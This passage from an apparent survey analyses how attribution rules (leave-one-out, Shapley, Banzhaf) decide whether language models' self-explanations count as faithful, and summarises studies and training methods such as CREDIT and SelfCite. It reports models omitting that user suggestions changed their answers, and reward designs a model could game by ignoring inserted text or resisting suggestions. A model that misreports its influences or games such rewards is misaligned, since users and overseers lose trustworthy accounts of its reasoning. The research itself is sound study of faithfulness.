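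Splitting a segment has similar effects. If the wind forecast consists of two sentences, "Monday's forecast is out" and "It predicts strong wind", the model may need both to know which day will be windy. As separate segments, they would each score 3.5 under Shapley and Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out they would each score 7, doubling the forecast's total to 14.

Users have to choose how to divide the input into units, because software can't settle this for them. Captum, a toolkit for explaining models, lets users group words so that it removes them together and gives them one score. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) suggests grouping a city with its state, or a name with its pronoun, since they often go together. The natural units for checking a self-explanation are the ones it cites. If a model cites documents, for example, the units are documents, because its explanation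 doesn't cover individual sentences.

Like AttriBoT and TextGenSHAP, MExGen scores larger units first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones. It starts with sentences and splits them into phrases or words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies MExGen to questions about short passages, splits only the top-scoring sentence. If another sentence repeats the answer, the words in that sentence are not scored individually.

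*TracLLM*, which also narrows its search from large groups to small ones, includes a proof of when this is safe with Shapley values. The proof uses a payoff of 1 if the model produces exactly the original output and 0 otherwise. If any one of certain texts is enough for that output, or if the output needs all of them, every group that contains at least one of these texts has a positive Shapley value. The search therefore won't discard these groups if it keeps enough groups at each stage. The proof doesn't cover segments whose effects cancel each other.

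Segments of different lengths also need a common basis for comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide each segment's score by its number of tokens (words or parts of words) when they rank segments for their tests. If the council's order had 24 tokens and the wind forecast had 5, the order would score 1 per token and the forecast 1.4, so the forecast would rank higher even though its total effect is much smaller.

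### MExGen compared with self-explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested self-explanations against MExGen's scores. They had two models, Granite-3.3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, summarise news articles. They showed each model its summary and the article, divided into the same numbered segments that MExGen used, and asked it to list the most important segments in order. They then removed segments from the article, starting from the top of each list, until a fifth of the article was gone, and measured how far the payoff fell as segments were removed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

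| Articles | Model | Payoff | Leave-one-out | Regression | Shapley-style | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite | Log-probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite | Text only | 14.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek | Text only | 12.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite | Log-probability | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite | Text only | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
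| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek | Text only | 13.5 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 |

The choice of payoff made far more difference than the choice of attribution rule. On XSUM, Granite's self-explanations did half as well as MExGen's regression with a log-probability payoff, and 81 per cent as well with a text-only one. For a given payoff, leave-one-out was at most 8 per cent behind the best rule. DeepSeek's self-explanations matched leave-one-out on one set of articles.

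However, the setup limited how much the three rules' results could differ. For these two models, MExGen always used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split. The regression and the Shapley-style average then removed at most two or three segments at a time, so they only tested inputs close to the full context. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values could have ranked repeated evidence quite differently.

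The comparison also favours MExGen. Its segments were chosen using the same payoff that was later used to score the lists, while the models were given no information about which payoff would be used. The curve also measures damage against the amount of text removed, so it rewards putting short, influential segments first. The models were prompted only for the most important segments, so one that correctly listed a long, decisive sentence first could lose points for the sentence's length.

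## How the choice of rule changes which self-explanations count as faithful

A reference attribution is a list of numbers, but a self-explanation is usually a sentence, so to compare them an experimenter has to turn the sentence into a set of segments, a ranking or a list of shares, and then choose a measure of agreement. These choices determine which axioms affect whether the explanation counts as faithful.

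Asking the model for numbers doesn't avoid the problem. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT rated the importance of every word in a film review from −1 to 1. For one short review it gave two words 0.5, two words 0.75 and everything else 0. These ratings add up to 2.5, but ChatGPT's confidence in its verdict could be at most 1, so the ratings can't be shares of that confidence. An experimenter can compare the order of the ratings with a reference attribution, but not their sizes.

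### Measures of agreement

Four measures cover most cases:

- Top-segment match checks whether the segment that the model names as most important has the highest score.
- Overlap compares the named segments with the reference set, which contains every segment that scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of named segments that belong to the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the model names. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
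- Rank correlation compares the whole order. Kendall's version counts the pairs of segments that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses it to check whether a model ranks features the same way under different prompts.
- Balanced accuracy treats the self-explanation as a yes/no claim about each segment. It averages the share of influential segments that the model names and the share of the others that it leaves out.

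An explanation that names every segment or none has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however many segments are influential. Zhou and colleagues use this measure and pool the results over all their questions. They discard cases as unclear when the model repeats its answer in exactly two of the four reruns without the information.

| Measure | Axioms that matter |
|---|---|
| Top-segment match | Symmetry, because copies tie and naming any of them counts as a match |
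| Overlap above a threshold | Null, because an irrelevant segment stays below any positive threshold; efficiency only if the threshold is a percentage of the total |
| Rank correlation | Symmetry, because copies tie |
| Balanced accuracy | Null; also full-context null if single removals decide which segments are influential |
| Error in percentages | Efficiency |

Suppose a model ranks the segments of the bridge example exactly as Shapley values do, with the three reports of the council's order first, then the wind forecast, the two river segments and the paintwork. With the usual correction for ties, the Kendall correlation between the model's ranking and each rule's ranking is 1 for Shapley, 0.65 for Banzhaf and −0.52 for leave-one-out.

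Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number would leave these correlations unchanged, so they don't depend on whether the scores add up. But requiring efficiency still affects the ranking, because Shapley is the only semivalue that satisfies it. An experimenter who picks Shapley values because they add up, and then compares only ranks, has chosen the ranking for a property that the comparison doesn't measure.

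Percentages do depend on efficiency. Suppose the model attributes 59 per cent to the council's order, 24 to the river segments and 17 to the wind, which matches the Shapley values. Rescaled to add up to 100, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 74 and 26, so 59 of the model's 100 points are misplaced under that rule. The rescaled Banzhaf values are 51, 29 and 20, so only 8 points are misplaced.

How much the rule affects a ranking depends on the payoffs. *Power index rankings in bicameral legislatures and the US legislative system* (2017) cites earlier work in which different rules produced radically different rankings of the same players, but finds only two possible rankings for a simple model of the US legislature.

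### Five self-explanations and their F1 scores

The table shows scores for four self-explanations of the bridge answer, using a threshold of 6.5. At this threshold, the reference set is S1, S5 and S6 under leave-one-out, S1 to S4 under Shapley, and S1 alone under Banzhaf. The last row uses a different context, with only the three reports of the council's order.

| Self-explanation | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
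|---|---|---|---|
| "Mainly S1" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "The fact stated in S2, S3 and S4" | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| "S5 and S6 combined" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| "S2" | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "None of the documents" (only S2, S3 and S4 in the context) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

For example, under Shapley, "the fact stated in S2, S3 and S4" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4 because it leaves out S1, so its F1 is 0.86. For "none of the documents", F1 is 0/0 when the reference set is also empty, which the table counts as full agreement.

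In the full bridge context, the river explanation scores best under leave-one-out, the council's order under Shapley, and the wind forecast under Banzhaf. Balanced accuracy ranks the same explanation first under each rule.

The threshold can matter as much as the rule. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 adds the three reports to the Banzhaf reference set, which then matches the Shapley set. F1 rises from 0 to 0.86 for "the fact stated in S2, S3 and S4" and falls from 1 to 0.40 for "mainly S1". Experimenters who report F1 should therefore do so at several thresholds.

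Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned ContextCite's scores into citations with a more elaborate procedure. They dropped every sentence that scored below 1.5 in log-odds, merged the remaining neighbouring sentences, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. They then kept the highest-scoring passages, up to four, until these made up 0.7 of the total. In the bridge example, 1.5 equals 15 units of payoff and the highest Banzhaf value is 7, so the procedure would cite nothing, although the context raises the probability of "yes" from 10 to about 87 per cent. If the three reports were merged before scoring, the merged passage would score 24 and be cited.

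The threshold is probably less strict in practice, because the log-odds of a long statement can move much further than those of a single "yes". But Chuang and colleagues discarded training examples in which more than 30 per cent of the statements had no citation left. This may have removed answers with repeated evidence as well as answers from memory.

### Naming one copy, or none

The self-explanation "S2" has an F1 of 0.40 under Shapley, the same as "mainly S1", although the council's order is worth 24 and the wind forecast 7. "S2" loses points for leaving out S3 and S4, which report the same fact as S2.

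In *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) use a score that is more lenient when the context contains copies of the same evidence. They split the context into three regions and find which ones are enough by themselves for the model to answer correctly. Within each of these regions, they mask groups of words to find the ones the model needs. Half of the score is for naming any keyword in the region, and half is for the share of needed groups that the model's keywords hit. Only the best-scoring region counts, so a model can get full marks by naming one copy. But if an answer needs facts from two different regions, no region is enough by itself and the score can't be calculated.

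The explanation "none of the documents" is harder to judge. When the context contains three copies of a report, each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0, so the explanation counts as faithful at any positive threshold. Under Banzhaf, each copy scores 6, so the explanation counts as faithful at a threshold of 6.5 but not at 5.5. Under Shapley, it counts as unfaithful at both thresholds.

"None" is true if it means that no single report was necessary, but users will probably take it to mean that the model answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues tell models to write "none" "if you answered from your own knowledge alone". With three copies of a report, "none" would be false in that sense, because removing all three lowers the log-odds by 2.4, but a leave-one-out test would mark it as correct. Their main experiments avoid this conflict by supplying one piece of information at a time, so leave-one-out,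 Shapley and Banzhaf all agree.

### The claim that each rule tests

Liu and colleagues note in their AttriBoT paper that a source can be important in many senses, each with its own score. Here are three claims about S2 in the bridge example, with the rule that tests each one.

| Claim about S2 | Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without it, the answer would have been weaker" | Leave-one-out | 0 | False |
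| "It accounts for about a fifth of the context's effect" | Shapley | 8 out of 41 | True |
| "If you delete other segments at random, adding it strengthens the answer by 0.6 on average" | Banzhaf | 6 | True |

The three verdicts don't conflict, because they are about different claims. A chatbot is unlikely to make the Banzhaf claim unless asked, so Banzhaf values seem better suited to predicting the effects of random deletions than to checking ordinary self-explanations.

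*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that one prediction can have more than one true explanation, even when the model is trivial. Its example is a model that scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The model scores "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" 0.9.

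One true explanation names "very" and "good", which are both needed to produce 0.9 and are together enough to do so. Camburu and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient subset. The Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" ranks above "very". This ranking is also true by the Shapley rule's own standard, since the model would use "nice" if "good" were missing. Leave-one-out gives "very" and "good" 0.2 each and "nice" 0, so here it picks out the same words as the minimal sufficient subset.

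Sufficiency and attribution give different results when the context contains copies. Any one report of the council's order is enough to make "yes" more likely than not, so S2, S3 and S4 are each a minimal sufficient subset for that answer. "S2" is therefore a correct reply to "Which document would have been enough?", although its F1 is 0 under both leave-one-out and Banzhaf.

Much of the disagreement in the F1 table arises because F1 splits one claim into several. It treats "the fact stated in S2, S3 and S4", which is a claim about one fact, as three claims about single reports. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, instead score a group as one player. Grouping the three reports and the two river segments puts the council's order first under all three rules. "Mainly S1" is then wrong under every rule, although it had a perfect F1 under Banzhaf.

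If groups are scored, a model could get credit for the whole 41 by naming all seven segments, so the experimenter has to check that each member belongs in the group. Restoring S2 after removing all three reports brings back the full 24, and removing S5 from the full context causes a drop of 10. S7 makes no difference in either test.

### Effects that an average can hide

Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages, which can be misleading for a claim like "this document counted in favour of my answer". Nagarajan and colleagues study contextual distractors, which are image features that lower the score of the correct class when the rest of the image is visible, but may raise it when little else is. Suppose a context has two segments, and one of them adds 3 to the payoff when it is alone but subtracts 1 when the other is present. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1, so both rules support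 the claim. Its leave-one-out score is −1, because the segment counted against the answer in the context that the model actually read.

Nagarajan and colleagues compare such averages with the least core, an older idea from game theory. It divides the payoff of the full context so that the largest shortfall between what any group of segments receives and what it is worth by itself is as small as possible. In the bridge example, this gives 7 to the wind forecast, 8 to each report and 0 to the paintwork, as Shapley does. But it allows any split of the 10 between S5 and S6 that leaves neither score negative. The least core therefore supports the claim that 24 per cent came from the two river segments together, without implying that each contributed 12. That seems an advantage for checking self-explanations, since the payoffs give no reason to favour either segment. A benchmark that needs one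 score per segment would need a further rule for choosing the split.

### One reference for all models

Matching the rule to the claim makes it harder to compare models. If experimenters choose the rule after reading the self-explanation, they can make any of the wind, council and river explanations rank highest. A model that makes vague claims may also face easier tests than one that makes specific claims. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by applying the same rule, their removal test, to every model.

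Some common measures of faithfulness don't need a reference attribution. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures whether a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour, which works for any kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. This tests claims directly, but only if they take the form of an edit.

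Scoring models against the same reference attribution can favor the less informative explanation. Suppose two models have the same payoffs on a context containing three copies of a report. One explains, "Any of the three reports would have been enough." The other explains, "None of the documents." With leave-one-out as the common reference, the second explanation gets an F1 of 1 and the first gets 0, although the first would tell a user more.

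Limiting the comparison to segments on which the rules agree would leave little to test. At a threshold of 6.5 in the bridge example, the rules agree only that S1 belongs in the reference set and S7 doesn't. Limiting it this way would also exclude the repeated and joint evidence that is hardest to describe correctly. Camburu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of explanation methods used artificial data on which the two kinds of true explanation they distinguish coincide, which can give the impression that there is only one true explanation.

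A better way to make models comparable is to ask them all the same precise question. If the question is "Which documents, if removed one at a time, would have changed your answer?", leave-one-out is the right reference for every model, and "none" can be a good reply. If the models are instead asked for percentages of the context's effect, the reference has to be efficient. Using the same question keeps the main advantage of a common standard and stops experimenters from choosing the rule afterwards.

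Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this. In their standard instruction, they ask the model for information that the answer "depends on", which leaves it unclear what to say about copies. In a stricter version, they ask only for information without which the answer would have been different, and the model must write "none" if there isn't any, even if some information agrees with the answer. That wording matches their test much better, but it still doesn't specify whether to imagine removing one copy or all of them.

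The benchmark also has to calculate the scores that its chosen rule defines. *llmSHAP* proves that a faster variant of Shapley values, which uses a sliding window over the text, violates both efficiency and symmetry. An experimenter who checks percentages against that variant can therefore no longer use Shapley's axioms to justify the check.

### What training would reward

The choice of reference matters more in training, where a model learns to say whatever scores well. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives a model a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an inserted word or phrase that changed its decision, or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues train models to name a piece of information if removing it changes the answer, and to write "none" otherwise. Both test one addition or removal at a time, as leave-one-out does.

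Suppose a developer rewards a model for mentioning exactly the segments that score above 6.5. The table shows what the model would learn to say about three segments that are together worth 24.

| Reference | Three copies | Three segments that the answer needs together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Mention none (0 each) | Mention all (24 each) |
| Shapley | Mention all (8 each) | Mention all (8 each) |
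| Banzhaf | Mention none (6 each) | Mention none (6 each) |

Training on leave-one-out teaches the model to report joint evidence and omit duplicated evidence. The more sources repeat a fact, the less training encourages the model to cite any of them, so it could write "none" under some of its best-supported answers. Zhou and colleagues recognise that detecting information that matters only jointly would require removing combinations, and that the computation needed grows with the amount of information.

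Shapley and Banzhaf values don't reward the model for distinguishing copies from joint evidence, because each segment gets the same score in either case. Whether the model should mention the segments depends on how many there are. With two, each scores 12 under both rules, and the model should mention them. With four, each scores 6 under Shapley and 3 under Banzhaf, so both rules reward the model for leaving them out.

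A target limited to one item can leave out evidence that the answer depends on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, builds its training explanations around a single influential word. If an answer needs two words together, a model trained this way would learn to report only one of them.

Chuang and colleagues reward the whole set of citations at once. The reward is the log-probability of the statement with only the cited sentences present, minus its log-probability with only those sentences removed. For a cited set E in a full context N, this has the form

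v(E) − v(N without E).

With three copies worth 24, the reward is −24 for citing none, 0 for citing one or two, and 24 for citing all three. This encourages the model to cite every copy, which leave-one-out does not. But the rewards are the same for three segments that the answer needs together, because replacing v with v*, the payoff function that turns copies into joint evidence, doesn't change the formula's value for any set. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to list all the right segments, but not to say how they combine.

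Adding irrelevant citations also doesn't lower the score under the formula. In the bridge example, citing S1 to S6 scores 41, with or without the history of the paintwork. Chuang and colleagues limited the length of citations and balanced their training pairs so that the preferred answer didn't cite more sentences than the rejected one. The average citation grew from 84 tokens to 106 with the balancing and to 153 without it.

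A model can also earn rewards by changing its answers instead of its reports. Under the reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a model that learned to ignore every insertion and never mention one would receive the maximum reward. The paper's main evaluation measure wouldn't credit this model, because the measure is the correlation between mentions and influence across the dataset, and neither would vary. Zhou and colleagues measure influence again after training, since training can change how often a model follows a suggestion.

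A developer who wanted to reward a model for distinguishing copies from joint evidence would have to test the relation the model states, by removing the segments both separately and together. "None" would then earn no reward when the context contains copies, because removing all the copies together would change the model's answer.

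## What tests of self-explanations have found, and which rule they used

Most tests of self-explanations add one item to a prompt, such as a hint or a user's suggestion, and check whether the model's answer changes. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf give the same score when only one item can be removed, so the results of these tests don't depend on the choice of rule. A few studies score several items at once, and their results can depend on the rule.

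### Eleven frontier models and a user's suggestion

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models in October 2026 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The user added a suggestion to each question: "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model answered every question twice, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, and ended each answer with its "RELIED ON" line. The researchers used four runs on the question without the suggestion to decide whether the suggestion had been influential.

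Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.66. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
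| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named at most 31 per cent of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini named most suggestions whether or not they had changed its answer, so its reports were nearly as uninformative. Zhou and colleagues also searched the rest of the responses and found the influence disclosed in at most 3 per cent of the influential cases they checked.

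For each model, suggestions changed the answer in only 126 to 396 of about 3,400 responses, mostly on questions about misconceptions. A typical user would therefore rarely see a false "none", but would see it when the model had just adopted the user's view.

A model's accuracy also depended on where the information came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8 per cent of influential user suggestions, but 92 per cent of influential answer keys in its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything). It almost never named an answer key that made no difference. This suggests that the low scores for user suggestions don't come from a general inability to report influence.

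### Training the final line

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method called CREDIT, which needs no human labeling. A model answers a question, and the reruns show whether the added information was influential. The experimenters correct the "RELIED ON" line to match, leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the result.

The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training for three of the models. The last two columns cover only responses whose answer agreed with the user's suggestion.

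| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The results for answers that match the suggestion are more informative than the results for all answers. A program that named the suggestion whenever it matched the answer would score between 0.76 and 0.89 on all answers, because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. On matching answers alone, the same program would score 0.50. The trained models score much higher than that, so they have learned to do more than check whether the answer matches the suggestion.

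Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning didn't have the same effect. After this training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.74 in its hidden reasoning and 0.50 in the final line that users see.

The trained Qwen3-8B still made mistakes in 339 of 2,121 responses. In 142 of those mistakes, it wrongly credited information for its answer, and in 139 of the 142, the answer agreed with that information. The model would usually have given the same answer without the information, but its explanation ended with "I would not have given this answer without it".

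These errors were more common when the model's answers were less consistent. The model wrongly credited information in 40 per cent of cases where three of the four reruns without it gave the same answer, compared with 16 per cent where all four did. Some of these may not be real errors, because a single response can depend on information that the model usually doesn't need. A yes/no label can't record this, but a payoff based on the answer's probability would show a small positive effect.

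Repeating the question without the suggestion is still more accurate than asking the model. One extra run matches the four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly inflated because the extra run was one of the four. A trained self-explanation has the advantage of needing no further runs.

### From suggestions to documents

CREDIT's training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. The gains partly carried over to kinds of information it left out. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user who claimed to be an expert. It barely changed for notes in the system prompt.

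Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered the balanced accuracy of its reports about search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none". A model can therefore score well on a benchmark that tests only one kind of information without having learned to report influence in general.

In the paper's closest test to a check on document citations, Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B science questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer. Before training, the model named 98 per cent of influential passages and 65 per cent of the others. After training, it named 86 to 92 per cent of influential passages and 21 to 38 per cent of the others across training runs. So the untrained model credited documents too often and user suggestions too rarely. The frontier models' failure to mention suggestions may not carry over to documents, which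 Zhou and colleagues didn't test on them.

### Two items that disagree

Zhou and colleagues also used prompts with two pieces of information that supported different answers, such as a user's suggestion and a search result. They removed one piece at a time, which is leave-one-out with two removable items. CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.61 to 0.77 for the DeepSeek model. The remaining errors were mostly omissions. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it in only 8 or 9 per cent of cases.

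With two removable items, leave-one-out can differ from Shapley and Banzhaf, even if the items contradict each other. Suppose a model would answer X on its own, a user suggests Y, and a search result supports X.

| Information in the prompt | Answer | Payoff (1 if the answer is X) |
|---|---|---|
| None | X | 1 |
| Search result | X | 1 |
| User's suggestion | Y | 0 |
| Both | X | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives the suggestion 0 and the search result 1, because without the search result the model would have switched to Y. Shapley and Banzhaf give the search result 1/2 and the suggestion −1/2, which add up to zero because the model gives the same answer with both pieces as with neither. "I relied on the search result" is correct under leave-one-out, but it could mislead a user into thinking the model didn't know X. A fuller report would be that the search result kept the model from adopting the user's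 suggestion.

None of these prompts contained two pieces that supported the same answer. The published results therefore don't show what either the frontier models or the trained ones report when a context repeats a fact, the case where the three rules differ most.

### Hints and inserted words

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. About half of the hints affected the answer.

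| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. As with user suggestions, its default answer was that the added text made no difference.

The trained copy explains the original model, whose answers stay fixed. This avoids the problem that training a model to report on itself can change the behaviour it has to report. But it is a looser kind of self-explanation, because a user would be asking one model about another, even if the two started out identical.

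*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* inserts either a single word or a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model concludes that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's conclusion to Jordan wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation would mention that word.

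Before training, the correlation between whether an insertion was influential and whether the explanation mentioned it was close to zero. Reinforcement learning with the paper's reward for mentioning an insertion exactly when it mattered raised the correlation for inserted words to 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 on Qwen3-8B. Half of the insertions in these datasets are influential, so a correlation of r implies a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + r)/2, which is 0.77 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen.

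The models learned through supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But when asked to explain the decision, the same models did not mention the word. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between the reasoning and the final line, so a model that can detect an influence may still not report it.

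The results for inserted phrases are harder to trust. The paper gives the same correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for supervised training and for reinforcement learning, although one measures predictions and the other measures mentions. A match to three decimals on both models probably comes from a copying error.

The experimenters labelled the influential insertions only once, before training. This stops a model from earning rewards by changing its answers to fit its reports, but the labels can go out of date as the model changes. Zhou and colleagues tried a variant that recalculated influence for every response. Their model's accuracy rose from 63 to 79 per cent during training, which suggests that it earned rewards partly by resisting suggestions. It still named only 2 to 5 per cent of the influential suggestions. The variant also left out other parts of the original method, so its failure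 is weak evidence about that method.

### Single words in a sentence

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, every word of a text is removable, so the rules could give different results. The experimenters replaced each word in turn with "[REDACTED]" and recorded how much the probability of the model's label fell. For training, they treated the word with the largest fall, and so the highest leave-one-out score, as the correct explanation. They counted an explanation as faithful if redacting the named word changed the label.

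The table shows the results for short messages that two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, classified by sentiment.

| Explanation | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Word named by the untrained model | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Word with the highest leave-one-out score | 34.2% | 30.4% |

Removing even the highest-scoring word changed the label only about a third of the time. If the model chooses between two labels, no other single word can do better, because if removing any word pushes the label's probability below 50 per cent, removing the word that lowers it most will too. So in about two thirds of the messages, removing one word could not change the label, and the test marks every one-word explanation as unfaithful, even one that names the most influential word. This partly explains the low scores in the first row.

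After training, about 30 per cent of the smaller model's explanations and 26 per cent of the larger one's passed, on a different sample of messages. When the trained models could name any number of words, the rates rose to 45 and 44 per cent. Removing several words together can reveal an effect that repetition hides. But it also removes more of the text, so a longer list is more likely to pass whether or not its words mattered.

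### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, used Shapley values in a measure called CC-SHAP. It compares what drives a model's answer with what drives its explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value of every input token for each token of the answer, with that token's probability as the payoff.
2. Divide these values by the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs, and average them over the answer.
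3. Repeat both steps for the explanation.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites.

CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation says. In the bridge example, a model might explain, "I ignored the council's order." This explanation would get a perfect score if the same segments influenced it and the answer in the same proportions. CC-SHAP therefore can't check a self-explanation in the sense used here, although a low score may still indicate that a model produces its explanations and answers from different parts of the input.

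The choice of rule can affect the result. Suppose the explanation depends only on the three copies of the council's order, and depends on them in the same way as the answer does. The similarity between the answer's scores and the explanation's scores is then 0.81 under Shapley and 0.72 under Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out, the explanation's scores are all zero, so the similarity is undefined. The efficiency axiom matters less, because step 2 discards the total.

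Parcalabescu and Frank tested eleven open models that are now old, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. On the three tasks in their main results, average scores for explanations written after the answer were between −0.19 and 0.25, so the inputs that mattered for the answer had little in common with those that mattered for the explanation. Chat versions of the LLaMA 2 and Mistral models mostly scored higher than the base versions. The Shapley estimates were rough because they used only 2p + 1 runs for an input of p tokens, about as many as two random orders require. But the averages changed little when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the test.

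### Shapley values and financial predictions

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' statements directly with Shapley values. Four open models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences from tables of figures. The researchers asked each model whether a feature, such as a company's debt, would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. They then estimated the feature's Shapley values for 250 cases and checked whether these rose or fell as the feature increased. A correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 counted as neutral.

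The table shows how often the two agreed, averaged over the three tasks. The second column is for a prompt with an added request for a brief reason.

| Model | Impact only | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would agree a third of the time on average. But the three tasks have only 47 features in total, so a guesser could easily score anywhere from 20 to 47 per cent. Only Gemma's results are clearly above that range.

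The prompt may explain some of the disagreement. The models were asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", with no mention of their own predictions. A model could correctly answer that debt makes bankruptcy more likely and still fail the test because its own predictions followed a different pattern. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the feature names guided the models' answers, and suggest hiding them.

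A second study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), discusses two features in detail. Three models correctly described how a loan's grade affected their predictions. All three also described a higher debt-to-income ratio as making repayment less likely, but Gemma's Shapley values were positive at high ratios. Results for two features are only an illustration.

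Neither study needs the scores to add up, because both check only the direction of an effect. Banzhaf values could serve just as well.

### Citations and removal in blocks

In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce citations derived from ContextCite's scores, which approximate Banzhaf values. They tested it on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. The model's average F1 was 19.7 with prompting alone and 65.7 after training. ContextCite itself scored 68.9 but used 256 runs per statement, while the trained model needed no extra runs.

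SelfCite's reward, v(E) − v(N without E), splits the context into two segments, the cited sentences E and everything else. The reward equals the cited segment's score minus the other segment's score, whether the scores are computed with leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf.

For example, suppose a model cites only S2 in the bridge example. S2 alone is worth 24, the other six segments together are worth 41, and the full context is also worth 41. Leave-one-out gives S2 a score of 0 and the rest 17, while Shapley and Banzhaf give them 12 and 29. S2's score minus the rest's is −17 under all three rules. A developer who uses this reward doesn't have to choose between the rules, because switching rules changes both blocks' scores by the same amount, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

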